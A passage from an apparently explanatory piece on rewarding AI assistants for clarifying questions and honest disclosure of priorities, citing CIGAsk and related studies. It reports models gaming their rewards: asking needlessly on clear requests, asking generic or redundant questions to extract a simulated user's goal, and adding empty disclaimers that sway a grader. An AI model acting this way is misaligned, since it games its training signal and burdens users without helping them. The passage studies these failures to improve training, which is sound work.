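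A trainer could also reward an assistant for offering options that favour different aims. To test this, the trainer could show the lock company's three strategies to a separate model and tell it, in turn, that the owner most wants income, growth or secure jobs. If the model picks a different strategy each time, the assistant gets the full reward. If it picks the same one every time, the assistant has probably written three versions of one plan. Kim and colleagues have tried rewarding useful options, but their reward depends on whether an option matches a hidden wish, not on whether the options differ in what they favour.

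The arithmetic used in CIGAsk might also work for rewarding disclosure, because the assistant's choices reveal a priority even if the manager hasn't settled on one. A separate, fixed model would predict how the assistant would order new pairs of tickets, with and without the assistant's note about priorities.

| Note beside the ranking | Chance given to the assistant's actual order | Rise in log-likelihood |
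|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 |
| "I gave severity two-thirds of the weight" | 90% | 0.59 |
| "I weighted both equally" (untrue) | 30% | −0.51 |
| "You know your customers best" | 50% | 0 |

The figures are invented, and none of the training methods described here includes this reward. The reward would favour honest notes over false or empty ones without anyone having to decide how much severity should count. It would also reward the model for becoming easier to predict, for example by always putting the most severe ticket first, so the trainer would have to check that the rankings didn't get cruder.

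### Asking and disclaiming out of habit

A reward for asking can produce a model that asks too much. CIGAsk's model asked for clarification on about 26 per cent of clear requests. If 16 per cent of the test questions were ambiguous, as in the dataset as a whole, it queried roughly 270 ambiguous requests and 430 clear ones, so about six in ten of the requests it queried were clear. It asked less often on general-knowledge questions from outside its training, querying about 6 per cent of them in one set and 9 per cent in another.

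Part of the explanation may lie in the bonus, which weighs one kind of error against another, much as triage does. On an ambiguous request, asking instead of staying silent improves the bonus by 0.6, from −0.3 to +0.3. On a clear one, asking lowers it by 0.3. Failing to ask therefore counts as twice as bad as asking needlessly, and asking raises the expected bonus whenever the chance of ambiguity is above one in three. If the penalty for a needless question were 0.9, the threshold would be 60 per cent. Li and colleagues advise deployers to adjust the size of the bonus for their own users. Raising only the penalty for needless questions would more directly spare people who dislike interruptions.

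A model can also learn bad habits from the simulated user. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, found that a model can earn rewards with generic questions if the simulated user reveals its goal in reply to any question. They used a stricter user that gave details only when a question was specific and relevant. After training, their model asked 1.3 questions per customer-service task, down from 4.2, and completed 17.8 per cent of tasks, up from 14.9. Completion was 15.4 per cent when no questions were asked. When they instead rewarded questions that another model judged to be good, completion fell to 13.2 per cent.

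Vijayvargiya and colleagues saw other shortcuts. Without a check for repetition, their model asked for facts it already had, such as an exit code the user had just given. With all the rewards in place, it sometimes asked nothing. For example, CLARITI asked no questions about one fault report where GPT-5's questions were all unanswerable.

A model can learn to add empty disclaimers more easily than to ask good questions, because a disclaimer needs no reply from the user. Sharma and colleagues found that the model they used to grade answers sometimes graded identical advice differently because one version added "but you know best". A developer who trained on those grades could produce a model that tells a woman to leave her husband and then adds the same phrase. The developer can catch this by deleting the phrase and checking whether the user loses anything that could have helped her decide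 differently.
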